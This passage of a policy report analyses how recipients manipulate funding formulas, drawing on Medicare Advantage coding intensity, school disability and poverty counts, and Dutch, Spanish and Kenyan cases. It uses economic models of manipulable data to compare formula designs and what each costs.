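Insurers dispute MedPAC's estimates, and for a time they could cite CMS. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, pointed out that CMS had reviewed the data and called the 5.9% reduction "sufficient". MedPAC was then estimating that coding still raised scores by 10% after the reduction. The insurers were partly right that this estimate was too high, because MedPAC has since cut its figure for 2025 coding intensity, before the reduction, from 16.4% to 12.5%.

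A newer objection to MedPAC's 4% estimate of the coding difference is weaker, because it relies on a figure for an earlier year. Buck (2026), in a memo titled *MedPAC* from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, says that an analysis by CMS leaders put the true difference at only 1.5% to 2%. That figure is an estimate of what the difference would have been in 2022 if V28 had already been in force, whereas MedPAC's 4% is for 2026. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) explains that the CMS analysis used MedPAC's own method, and that both CMS and MedPAC found a 10% overpayment under the model actually in force in 2022. Adding four years of coding growth at MedPAC's assumed 0.7 points a year raises the CMS figure to between 4.3% and 4.8%, which roughly agrees with MedPAC's estimate.

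These replies also come from people with a stake in the argument. A former vice chair of MedPAC co-wrote the Schaeffer Center article. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped fund KFF's guide, has publicly praised V28, though KFF says it kept full editorial control. However, the arithmetic is easy to check without trusting either source.

A more serious objection is that private plans' members may be sicker. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and type of residence are equally ill on average in private plans and traditional Medicare, and it attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. When MedPAC tested this assumption by adding race and the original reason people qualified for Medicare, its estimates for 2024 changed by less than one point.

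Laboratory results give more direct evidence. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory data. It found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private plans' members than in traditional Medicare. But another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes was more common among private plans' members, so part of the difference in reported diabetes reflects actual illness.

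The method is least reliable for groups with few people left in traditional Medicare to compare against. By 2024, 78% of people with partial Medicaid benefits had joined private plans. MedPAC estimates coding intensity for this group at 25.9%, compared with 13.5% for people without Medicaid. This may be because plans code poorer members more heavily, or because the minority who stayed in traditional Medicare are unusually healthy.

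Other industry studies focus more on costs and favourable selection than on coding. In one, supported by AHIP, the data company Inovalon concluded that private plans attract costlier members and save Medicare money. The study followed only 10,287 people who had joined a plan at about age 65 and stayed for two years, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about 35 million members. Insurers also argue that MedPAC ignores the value of the extra benefits they provide. Those benefits may well be valuable, but they don't change how much Medicare pays.

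### AI and audits

AI makes chart reviews cheaper and easier to target. MedPAC says that some insurers and contractors use it to choose the records most likely to bring in money, citing company material from as early as 2020. Patil and Graham report that insurers also use it to read records and assign codes automatically. Correa and Patil report that companies now sell AI tools for adapting to V28. MedPAC's $24 billion figure includes both human and software reviews, so it doesn't show how much AI has added.

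Cheaper reviews would probably lead insurers to check more records. Suppose a new diagnosis is worth $1,968, as in the obesity example, and a human reviewer costs $30 per record. Reviews break even if about one record in 65 contains a new diagnosis. If software can do the work for $1, one in 1,968 is enough, so an insurer would have reason to review every member's records. Many of the diagnoses it finds could be real illnesses that a busy doctor forgot to report. Medicare would still overpay for them, because its weights are based on traditional Medicare, where doctors still forget to report such illnesses.

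AI could also suggest diagnoses during the visit, while it drafts the doctor's notes. The new rule on unlinked reviews would not affect those diagnoses, because each would be linked to a visit.

Medicare audits plans to check that medical records support the diagnoses the plans submitted. These audits can catch misreporting, but an accurate diagnosis passes no matter how hard the insurer searched for it. They have also been small. For payments made in 2007, CMS audited 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million. It did not audit payments for 2008 through 2010.

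CMS now uses a statistical model to predict which members' diagnoses are most likely to fail an audit, and concentrates on the tenth of each contract's members with the largest expected errors. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract, using more staff and what it called enhanced technology. It had already selected 58 contracts for audits of 2018 payments, and it selected 355 for audits of 2019 payments.

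Better detection will recover little if a plan has to repay only the overpayments that auditors find in their sample. If an audit of 201 members found that Medicare had overpaid by an average of $500 each, the plan would owe $100,500. If the plan had 50,000 similar members and CMS could apply that average to all of them, it would owe $25 million. CMS issued a rule in 2023 that allowed this for payments from 2018 onwards, but the insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had not followed the proper rulemaking procedure. CMS has filed a notice of appeal.

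## What does theory say makes a formula hard to game?

Medicare insurers, Texas school districts and Spanish towns all had to weigh the extra funding from recording one more person or diagnosis against the cost of doing so. A simple model of that choice shows what a government can change and what it gives up with each change.

### A model of one recipient

Suppose a formula pays a school district w dollars for each pupil with a disability label. The district can add m pupils who should not count, either by inventing them or by relabelling children whose needs have not changed. This costs the district cm²/2 dollars in staff time, paperwork and the risk of getting caught, so each added pupil costs c dollars more than the one before. The first few may be borderline cases that nobody would question, while later ones need more paperwork and more cooperative assessors.

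The district's profit from gaming is

wm − cm²/2

and it is largest when one more pupil would cost as much as the pupil brings in, which happens when cm = w. The district therefore adds m = w/c pupils, and the public overpays w × m, or w²/c.

If w is $1,000 and c is $50, the district adds 20 pupils. The first costs it $25 and the twentieth $975. A twenty-first would cost $1,025, so the district stops. The public overpays $20,000, of which the district spends $10,000 on the gaming itself and keeps the rest. If c halves to $25, perhaps because software now drafts the paperwork, the district adds 40 pupils and the public overpays $40,000. (Where a label obliges the district to provide services, w is what remains of the payment after the district has paid for them.)

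A notch makes gaming far more attractive. If c were €50 in Spain's municipal grant, a town far from any threshold would receive €96 for each false resident and would add about two. A town just short of 5,001 residents would gain an extra €17 for everyone on its register, or about €85,000, by reaching that threshold. Adding up to 60 false residents to reach it would be worthwhile.

Nobody knows the real value of c for school districts, but Cullen's study of Texas allows a rough guess. In the model, a 10% higher payment leads to 10% more gaming. For the invented Tennessee district, Cullen's estimate implied about four more labels after the same rise. If those four are a 10% increase in gaming, about 42 of the district's 300 labels, or one in seven, must already have resulted from gaming. Dividing the $3,012 payment per label by 42 gives a c of roughly $72. This is only an illustration, because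 it extrapolates from a small change in the payment down to a payment of zero. It also treats every label that responds to money as gaming, even if the child needed help.

### Three ways to reduce the overpayment

Since the overpayment is w²/c, a government can lower the payment per label, make manipulation costlier, or pay on a different variable.

Lowering the payment reduces the overpayment more than proportionally because w is squared. If the state halves the payment to $500, the district adds 10 pupils instead of 20, and the overpayment falls by three-quarters, to $5,000. But if the district also has 300 pupils who really are disabled, it loses $150,000 that was meant for them. The state could return that money as a flat amount for every pupil, but districts with many disabled pupils would still get too little and districts with few would get too much.

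Raising the cost of manipulation doesn't change the payment for genuine cases. If audits and second assessments double c to $100, the district again adds only 10 pupils, and the overpayment halves to $10,000. But the checks also apply to honest claims. If a second assessment costs $200, reassessing the 300 genuine pupils would cost $60,000 to save $10,000, so the state would have to check only a sample. Some people with valid claims also give up when asked for proof, as some New Jersey families probably did when districts checked their school-lunch forms.

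Paying on a different variable, such as total enrolment, can remove schools' incentive to label pupils, but the money then no longer follows differences in need. Khurana (2025), in *Optimal Special Education Identification Under State Finance Policies*, reports that the share of pupils in special education ranged from 13% in Texas to 20% in Massachusetts in 2022–23. Some of that gap reflects how readily schools label children, so a flat payment would miss need by less than the full seven points, but it would still give some places too much or too little. Schools can also game the new variable. Khurana cites research on New York in the 1990s, when the state paid according to where schools taught disabled pupils, and schools placed an unusual number in expensive separate settings.

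### Why to underweight data that recipients can manipulate

Gaming is harder to correct for when some districts are better at it than others. If c were $50 everywhere, each district would report 20 pupils too many, and the state could subtract 20 from every count. But suppose two districts each have 300 disabled pupils, and c is $50 in one and $25 in the other. They report 320 and 340, and the state cannot tell that the difference has nothing to do with need. Medicare's flat reduction in risk scores had the same problem.

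Frankel and Kartik (2019) worked out how much weight a rule should give to a number that recipients can manipulate, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, recipients differ in both true need and gaming ability, and the rule-maker sees one number that mixes the two. The payment is a flat amount plus a weight multiplied by that number. A larger weight lets payments follow need more closely, but it also makes gaming more profitable, so the number becomes a worse guide to need.

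A naive rule-maker looks at data from before the formula existed, finds that the number matches need one for one, and gives it a weight of 1. Recipients then start gaming, and the number no longer matches need one for one. The rule-maker can re-estimate the weight from the new data, watch recipients adjust, and repeat until the weight stops changing. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, it settles at 0.68. That weight best predicts need from the data recipients produce under it, but Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower weight gives more accurate payments. The best weight in the example is 0.59.

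Their formula for the rule-maker's loss shows why. The example assumes that need and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The rule-maker would get an error of 1.00 by ignoring the number and paying everyone the same.

| Weight on the number | Error from following need too loosely | Error from gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (naive) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (best prediction) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
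| 0.59 (best rule) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.00 (same payment for all) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The naive rule is no more accurate than ignoring the data. Re-estimating the weight removes about two-thirds of the error, and deliberately setting it below the new estimate removes about 9% of what is left. A government would find that last gain hard to keep. Recipients game less under the lower weight, which makes the number more reliable, so a statistician studying the new data would recommend raising the weight to 0.74. Gaming would then increase again if the government agreed.

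For schools, the result supports mixing weighted and census-based funding. The state would pay part of the extra cost of a disabled pupil for each pupil labelled disabled, and spread the rest across all pupils. The right split depends on how much districts differ in need and in gaming skill, so the 0.59 can't be assumed to apply. Frankel and Kartik also suggest discounting data more heavily when they are easier to manipulate, so a state would cut the weight on mild learning disabilities more than on blindness.

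This advice has exceptions. If the neediest districts are the worst at gaming, gaming shrinks the recorded gap between them and other districts. If the gaming is also mild, the best weight can be higher than 1, which widens the gap again. The advice can also reverse if the government wants a higher number for its own sake, for example because it thinks schools assess too few children.

### Cut-offs and strategic classification

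Some rules sort people into those who qualify and those who do not, as Colombia's poverty score did. Computer scientists call the study of gaming such rules strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can change the facts that the rule uses, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school considers the number of books in a child's home because it predicts success, so parents fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The Contestant changes the facts only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs, so the Jury does best by working out beforehand how far people will go and setting the rule accordingly. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to do this when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. For manipulation costs in general, they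 proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems.

The answer is often a stricter cut-off. In a simple case from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), a pass mark of 50 is perfectly accurate when nobody games, and a mark of 52 is perfectly accurate when people do. But the higher mark is accurate only because people with a true score of 50 or 51 game their way up to it, and anyone at that level who reports honestly fails. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which rules that better resisted gaming increased the burden on the people they judged and the unfairness between them. If Spain had raised its 5,000 threshold to allow for padded registers, honest towns that had just grown past 5,000 would have lost out.

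### A field experiment in Kenya

To use any of this, a government needs to know how hard each kind of manipulation is. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyan lenders already use phone records to decide who gets small loans, and borrowers have learned to game the lenders' rules. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. The economists built an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about how people used their phones and paid them each week according to a rule.

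The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use without rewarding any of it. In other weeks they paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, and chose the behaviour and the rate at random. As in the district model, they assumed that people increase a rewarded behaviour by w/c, where w is the rate paid and c is how hard the behaviour is to change, so the size of the increase reveals c. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, although that estimate is imprecise. Each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

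The economists then fitted two kinds of rule to predict outcomes such as a person's income. A standard rule uses the weights that best predict income from ordinary phone use. For the robust rule, a computer searches for the weights that give the smallest prediction error after people respond to them. For each set of weights it tries, it calculates how people would change their behaviour and measures the error on that changed behaviour.

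For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate. In the economists' simulations, simply dropping every easily manipulated behaviour sometimes made predictions worse, because even a behaviour that people can fake carries some information.

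In the final phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The economists randomly varied which rule applied and whether participants could see it. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), those who could see it got the formula in plain words and could use sliders to try out different amounts of calling and texting. The table shows the typical error in a weekly payment, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

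| | Rule kept secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised the error by 23%, while publishing a robust rule instead raised it by only 9.3%. When participants knew the rules, the robust one was 11% more accurate than the standard one, which was statistically significant. For income alone the gap was 5%, which could easily be chance.

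This is the best available test of the theory, but participants played for only a few dollars a week, while a school district may have millions at stake and years to study the rule. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even the better rule was poor at identifying who was rich. The economists' model predicted the published robust rule's error well, at $4.02, but its prediction for the published standard rule, $7.78, was far too high. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between rules than for predicting how much damage gaming will do.

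Governments often re-estimate a formula every few years instead, as Medicare does with its diagnosis weights. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, repeated re-estimation came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Four rounds would take 20 years if officials revised the formula every five years.

A state could not run an experiment that paid randomly chosen districts to falsify their records, but it could ask people who know the work which records are easiest to falsify. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the centre that ran the study, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. Their guesses matched the measured costs of manipulation only loosely (a correlation of 0.30). In simulations, rules built on the guesses still predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about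 as well. Even a rough idea of which variables are easiest to fake may therefore be useful.

### Keeping the formula secret

Keeping the rule secret is the obvious alternative, and it worked over the short run of the Kenyan experiment. When participants knew about the prize but not the rule, 39% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when they could see the rule.

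Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make a theoretical case for deliberate vagueness. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer publishes the pay for each task, the worker concentrates on the easy one. If the employer instead leaves it unclear which task will pay better, a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to put effort into both. Ederer and colleagues find conditions under which this vagueness beats any transparent scheme, even though it exposes the worker to more risk.

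A state could copy this by announcing that it will pay extra for either poverty labels or disability labels, and choosing between them after count day. Districts would have less reason to push up either count. But they would have to hire teachers in the spring without knowing whether the money would arrive in the autumn, which would be hardest on small districts with no reserves. The method also depends on recipients fearing risk. A large insurer that can absorb a bad year would work on raising whichever count paid more on average.

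A secret formula for public money also gives up the predictability and openness that are much of the reason to use a formula. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the results. The simplified Tennessee formula in the first section has only three unknowns: the base amount, the poverty weight and the disability weight. Anyone with the pupil counts and payments of three districts could usually find all three with school algebra. Secrecy also did not stop people from manipulating Colombia's second poverty survey.

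The Kenyan results suggest that publishing a formula does much less harm when the rule-maker has planned for it. A government can also publish what it pays for while keeping its checks a surprise, as Colombia did in its audit of ghost pupils.

### Work that the formula does not count

Funding based on a count can distort what recipients do, even if nobody can falsify the count. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides time among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for the measured tasks draws time away from the others. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary, even when the measurements are perfectly accurate.

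School funding has the same problem. A psychologist can spend a day assessing a new child, which may bring the district $3,012, or counselling children who already have a label, which brings in nothing extra. If the district steers psychologists towards assessments, labelled children could get less help than before, even if every new label is correct. Stricter audits would not fix this and could make it worse, because documenting each case takes time away from the children. A lower payment per label would help, but it would leave the district with less money for labelled children.

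### What the models assume

The district model assumes that each false record costs more than the last. That is reasonable when staff have to find another borderline child, but not when they can copy a file. The Colombian municipality that gave 45,000 people the same poverty score in a day evidently produced the last one as easily as the first. If every false record costs $200 and brings in $1,000, a recipient will add as many as it can get away with. Halving the payment to $500 would then make gaming less profitable but would not reduce the number of false records.

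The model also treats every extra label as gaming. Khurana instead assumes that schools want their pupils to do well but cannot tell exactly who needs special help, and label more children when they can afford to serve them. If a state treated this as gaming and cut the payment, children who benefited from the help would lose it.

The most important assumption is that the rule-maker knows how recipients could manipulate the formula. In Hardt and colleagues' game, both players know the costs of manipulation from the start. Misjudging the cost of a known kind of manipulation may be tolerable. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, includes a simulation designed to show how badly standard methods can fail. The standard rule's squared error was almost 4,000. The robust rule's was 1.9 when the rule-maker knew the true costs and 10.8 when the rule-maker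 thought manipulation was twice as costly as it was.

Methods of manipulation that nobody has thought of are more dangerous than known ones. Before measuring the costs of manipulation, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, then discussed such methods with the participants. They compared this to hiring "white hat" hackers, who attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They also warned that people might discover easier methods later.

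If the rule-maker overlooks a way to manipulate a variable, that variable will look safer than it is, and the robust rule will rely on it more heavily. In Kenya, making calls appeared to be about 14 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts, so the robust rule for income relied mostly on calls. An app that dialled numbers automatically could have suddenly made calls the less costly of the two to manipulate. None of these models includes the cost of discovering a new manipulation, since c covers only the cost of carrying out a known one.

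## Which designs resisted manipulation, and what did they cost?

A design has resisted manipulation if measured gaming fell after a government adopted it. By that test, the evidence is strongest for tighter checks by an outside agency, as in Spain, and for formulas that stop paying for the facts recipients can most easily change, such as census-based school funding and Medicare's V28. Having someone other than the recipients do the counting looks even stronger, but hardly anyone has measured gaming after such a change. All these designs also introduced new errors, usually by underpaying places with unusually high need or by relying on old or incomplete data.

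### Third-party reporting

The best general evidence for using outside data comes from income tax, where a taxpayer gains by understating income much as a school district gains by overstating need. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

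For most income, the tax authority did not have to trust the taxpayer, because an employer, bank or other third party had already reported it. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3% of third-party-reported income and 37% of self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from the self-reported 5%. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* summarises the economists' conclusion that tax evasion is low in rich countries mainly because cheating is difficult, not because people are reluctant to cheat.

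People who report their own income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways, and auditors miss some evasion, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large. The result may not carry over to school funding, though. An employer knows what it paid and can deduct wages from its taxable profit, so it has little reason to understate them. A parent who fills in a school-lunch form is a weaker check on the school, because reporting a low income can benefit both. An outside agency can also have its own motives, as Brazil's population estimates showed.

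### The Dutch disadvantage indicator

The Netherlands gives primary schools extra money for children whose background is likely to hold them back. From 2006 the amount depended on the parents' education. Parents reported their schooling on a form, and the school converted the answer into a weight. A child counted for an extra 0.3 if both parents had at most lower vocational education, and for an extra 1.2 if one of them had only been to primary school. Once a school's weights added up to more than 6% of its enrolment, it received about €3,250 for each further point of weight. For a school above that level, recording a child at 1.2 instead of 0.3 was worth about €2,925 a year.

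Wrong payments rose from €15 million in 2008 to €73 million in 2013, a fifth of the scheme's budget, according to *Resultaten verantwoordingsonderzoek 2013 bij het Ministerie van Onderwijs en Wetenschap (VIII)*, a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national court of audit. For 2011–12, inspectors found at least one wrong weight at 192 of the 200 schools they sampled. They found errors for about 27% of the pupils with a weight, but they checked only whether schools had processed parents' answers correctly, not whether the answers were true.

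Much of this was confusion. One school, for example, read "BS" on a form as *basisschool*, or primary school, when the parents had Bachelor of Science degrees. But some schools deliberately recorded a weight that the form did not support, and some restored the higher weight after a check had corrected it. High weights also lowered the test results that inspectors expected from a school. The education ministry acknowledged that it had agreed with parliament to accept the risk of misuse (Ministerie van OCW, 2013).

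The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, recommended an objective measure, even if it predicted disadvantage less well. The Ministerie van OCW was reluctant at first. Its letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2014), rejected two measures available from central records: ethnicity, which it called stigmatising, and household income, which it called a mediocre predictor. The ministry proposed to explore using parents' education as recorded by infant health clinics, but the court objected that this would only move the problem to someone else.

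In 2019 the ministry switched to an indicator that CBS, the national statistics office, calculates from existing records. Posthumus, Scholtus and Walhout (2019), in *De nieuwe onderwijsachterstandenindicator primair onderwijs*, explain how it works. CBS estimated how much various features of a child's background raise or lower scores on the test at the end of primary school, among children of similar intelligence. It kept six:

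- the mother's education
- the father's education
- the parents' country of origin
- how long the mother has lived in the Netherlands
- whether either parent is in a debt-restructuring scheme
- the average education of mothers at the school.

In one example, an invented boy called Joris has Dutch parents who both left education with a basic vocational diploma. He starts with 531.36 points and loses 1.44 for his mother's education, 1.12 for his father's and 0.10 for the other mothers at his school, leaving him with 528.70. The national average is about 535.

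Schools receive money only for pupils whose scores are in the lowest 15% nationally. CBS adds up how far each of these pupils falls below the national average, then subtracts an allowance so that schools with few such pupils get nothing. Suppose 40 of a school's 200 pupils are in the lowest 15%, and their scores average 529, which is 6 points below the national average. Their gaps add up to 240 points. If 529 is also the national average for pupils in the lowest 15%, the allowance is 12% of the school's enrolment (24 pupils) times the 6-point gap, or 144 points. The school's score is therefore 96, as if the ministry paid for 16 of the 40 pupils.

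A school can still raise its score by enrolling more disadvantaged children, but that is a real change in its intake. The school no longer supplies any data about their parents, so it cannot inflate the score by misreading a form or changing a weight.

The amount of gaming the switch prevented is harder to estimate, because the ministry had also checked the records of about 800 schools that received most of the money. According to the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister voor basis- en voortgezet onderwijs en media* (2018), these checks had left the records largely in order by February 2018. The ministry was reclaiming about €32 million for three school years, or roughly €11 million a year, compared with €73 million of wrong payments in 2013. The two figures come from different checks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how far errors had fallen. An earlier round of checks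 in 2008 had also reduced errors, but the improvement did not last, so the indicator's main advantage may be that it does not need such checks.

CBS's *Monitor Risico-indicator onderwijsachterstanden* (2026) describes useful yearly checks on whether the scores are plausible and the model performs well, but these checks do not measure gaming.

The indicator is probably a better guide to disadvantage than the old weights, which sorted children into three groups by parental education alone. Its errors are mostly in different places:

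- The education register is incomplete, especially for older, less educated and foreign-educated parents. CBS fills the gaps with estimates that use facts such as income. The results are unreliable for schools with 40 pupils or fewer.
- For about 7% of children, one or both parents or the child are missing from the population register. CBS usually copies the score of a similar child, but if the child is unregistered, it picks another child at random, from the same school if possible.
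- The ministry uses data from 1 October to set funding for the following school year, so a school that takes in many disadvantaged children in November has to wait.

The statistical model also goes out of date. The original used pupils tested between 2007–08 and 2013–14. CBS updated it for scores published in 2022, and its *Herijking risico-indicator onderwijsachterstanden basisonderwijs* (2026) proposes a larger revision. Of 6,198 schools, 693 that received nothing under the current method would get money under the new one, and 129 would lose all of theirs. About one school in eight would therefore start or stop receiving money without any change in its pupils. The sums are small, but the changes show that a school's payment now depends partly on statisticians' choices. Even the new model's ten features explain only about 16% of the variation in test scores. Much of the remaining 84% has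 nothing to do with disadvantage, so that figure is not a measure of the model's error.

The proposed model would intrude on families' privacy by using household wealth, problem debts and whether the police had suspected a parent of a crime in the past year. Even the 2019 version subtracts 2.29 points if the parents come from Turkey, although the ministry had rejected ethnicity as stigmatising five years earlier. A simpler indicator would intrude less but miss more of the children the money is meant for.

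### Title I and the Census Bureau

Title I is the main federal programme for American schools with many poor children. Its four formulas start from the Census Bureau's estimate of the number of children aged 5 to 17 in poor families. The Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* lists some smaller groups that also count, including children in institutions for neglected or delinquent children. The government multiplies the count by a figure based on the state's average spending per pupil, then scales the results down to fit the money Congress has provided.

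The bureau produces its estimates by combining survey answers with tax returns, food-assistance records and other data. A district therefore cannot raise its main count by approving more lunch forms. Until 1998–99 the money went first to counties and then to districts, according to the National Academies' *Title I Allocation Procedures*. Since 1999–2000 the government has calculated each district's grant directly. The new estimates were meant mainly to replace figures from a once-a-decade census, not to stop cheating.

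The estimates are still about two years old by the time schools spend the money. If a factory closes in the summer, its town's grant will not reflect the extra poverty that autumn. The estimates can also jump from year to year, which the Congressional Research Service (2009) listed as a likely issue for Congress to consider. Part of any jump may be statistical error, which matters most in small districts and in districts near the minimum numbers of poor children that the formulas require. A district just above a minimum could lose a grant because its estimate fell, even if no family's income changed.

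Federal law also requires districts to distribute Title I money among schools by poverty, but the bureau's estimates generally stop at the district level. For decades, districts have mainly used eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches instead, according to the Congressional Research Service. A school that inflates its lunch count may therefore get money that would have gone to other schools in the district, although the district's total stays the same. The outside count has protected the allocation to districts, but the allocation to schools is still open to the kind of manipulation found in Chicago.

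No study appears to have tested whether districts game the Title I estimates. Districts have few obvious ways to do so, which makes the lack of evidence of gaming somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker support for the design than a measured fall in gaming would be.

### Direct certification and community eligibility

In direct certification, American schools match pupils to benefit records instead of collecting lunch forms. Under the Community Eligibility Provision, which Congress created in 2010, a school can serve free meals to everyone and stop collecting meal applications if at least 25% of its pupils are matched this way. The minimum was 40% until 2023.

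The government multiplies the share of matched pupils by 1.6 instead of counting poor children one by one. It pays the full free-meal rate for that share of meals and a much lower rate for the rest. A school that matches 250 of its 500 pupils receives the full rate for 80% of its meals, and a school that matches 62.5% receives it for all of them. The multiplier allows for children who would have qualified through a form, but it is the same everywhere. In the first school, the government pays too much if only 65% of the pupils would have qualified, and too little if 90% would have.

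In 2017–18, schools that used the scheme made errors in 2.7% of their decisions about pupils' eligibility, compared with 20.0% in schools outside it (Milfort, 2021, *Third Access, Participation, Eligibility, And Certification Study (APEC-III), SY 2017-18*). The error rate was also much lower for pupils whom schools had matched directly than for those who had applied with a form.

This comparison exaggerates how well community eligibility prevents gaming. The study compared different schools in the same year rather than following schools as they joined. Many errors on forms are also honest mistakes, and some leave children worse off. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Understanding Errors in the School Meals Programs* describes an earlier study in which 15% of children who applied received too large a subsidy and 8% received too small a one. More than a third of the children whom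 schools turned down should have qualified. Some errors also disappeared only because the rules changed, since a free meal for a rich child is an error at an ordinary school but is allowed at a community-eligibility school.

The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank, objects to this last point, arguing that community eligibility spends money meant for poor children on better-off ones. It wants to repeal community eligibility but keep direct certification. This would keep the accuracy gained from matching, but schools would again have to rely on forms for families without benefits, some of whom would go hungry or lie. A government choosing between the two policies has to weigh paying for richer children's lunches against missing some poor children.

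The gaps in benefit records also affect any other funding that uses the same poverty count. Some districts, including Chicago, have filled those gaps with a new income form, which staff can falsify just as they could the old one.

### Fixed pots and flat cuts

Governments can also cap the total and divide it in proportion to a count, such as the number of poor children in each district. If three districts each have 1,000 poor children and share $3 million, each gets $1 million. Title I works roughly this way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Allocation of Funds Under Title I-A* explains, though minimum grants and "hold harmless" rules, which limit how far a district's grant can fall, complicate the division.

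| District | Honest counts | All inflate by 10% | Only A inflates by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,064,516 |
| B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $967,742 |
| C | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $967,742 |

If every district inflates its figures by the same percentage, the shares stay the same and the government loses nothing. If only A inflates its figures, B and C receive less money. They could protect themselves by inflating theirs too, which would return everyone to $1 million but waste staff time in all three districts.

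The cap does little to discourage inflation when many districts share the money. The gain from the first false child is

(P / C) × (1 − s)

where P is the pot, C the total count and s the district's own share of it. With three equal districts, that is $667. With 1,000 equal districts and the same amount per child, it is $999, almost as much as under a formula with no cap. If one of the 1,000 districts added 100 false children, it would gain about $99,890, while each honest district would lose $100. Few would notice a loss that small, let alone investigate it. Spain's grant was a fixed pot, and towns still padded their registers.

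Cutting every payment by the same percentage has a similar effect. Suppose the government instead pays $1,000 per child with no cap, and district A reports 1,100 children. The bill rises to $3.1 million. If the government then cuts all payments by 3.2% to recover the extra $100,000, each district receives the same amount as it would from the fixed pot. For the same reason, Medicare's flat reduction in risk scores hurt insurers that coded modestly.

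Both methods can still be worthwhile because they limit what taxpayers lose. They work best when all recipients inflate their figures by about the same percentage. An outside check on a sample of recipients could establish whether they do. Hold-harmless rules slow correction because they protect a district from a sudden fall in its grant, even when the earlier grant was too high.

### How the designs compare

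In the table, "strength" refers to the evidence that the design reduced gaming, which can be weak even where the design makes good sense.

| Design | Best evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party reporting (Danish tax) | Evasion of 0.3%, against 37% on self-reported income | Strong for tax, indirect for grants | Needs an independent party that already knows the fact |
| Indicator from state records (Netherlands) | Schools no longer report parents' education | Gaming since the change not measured | Missing data, small-school errors, less privacy |
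| Census Bureau estimates (Title I) | Districts do not supply the main count | Gaming not measured | Old and unstable figures, none for single schools |
| Benefit matching and community eligibility | Errors of 2.7%, against 20.0% in other schools | Fair for errors, weak for gaming | Misses poor families without benefits, pays for better-off pupils |
| Tighter checks on town registers (Spain) | Excess towns above 5,000 residents fell by about 70% | Fairly strong | More paperwork, especially for immigrants |
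| Log-in records (Ohio) | Exposed ECOT's overpayment | Strong for detection, unknown for deterrence | Misses offline work |
| Surprise headcounts (Colombia) | Found 148,410 ghost pupils | Strong for detection, unknown for deterrence | Visits to schools across the country |
| Census-based funding | Disability labels fell after states adopted it | Fairly strong | Too little money where need is high |
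| Cap on paid labels | Some Oregon districts raised their count to the cap | Weak | Hits districts with many disabled pupils |
| Dropping or merging diagnoses (V28) | Halved the excess in private plans' risk scores | Strong for payments, first year only | Can underpay for the sickest patients |
| Flat cut (Medicare) | Coding kept growing | Strong evidence that it did not stop gaming | Penalises modest coders |
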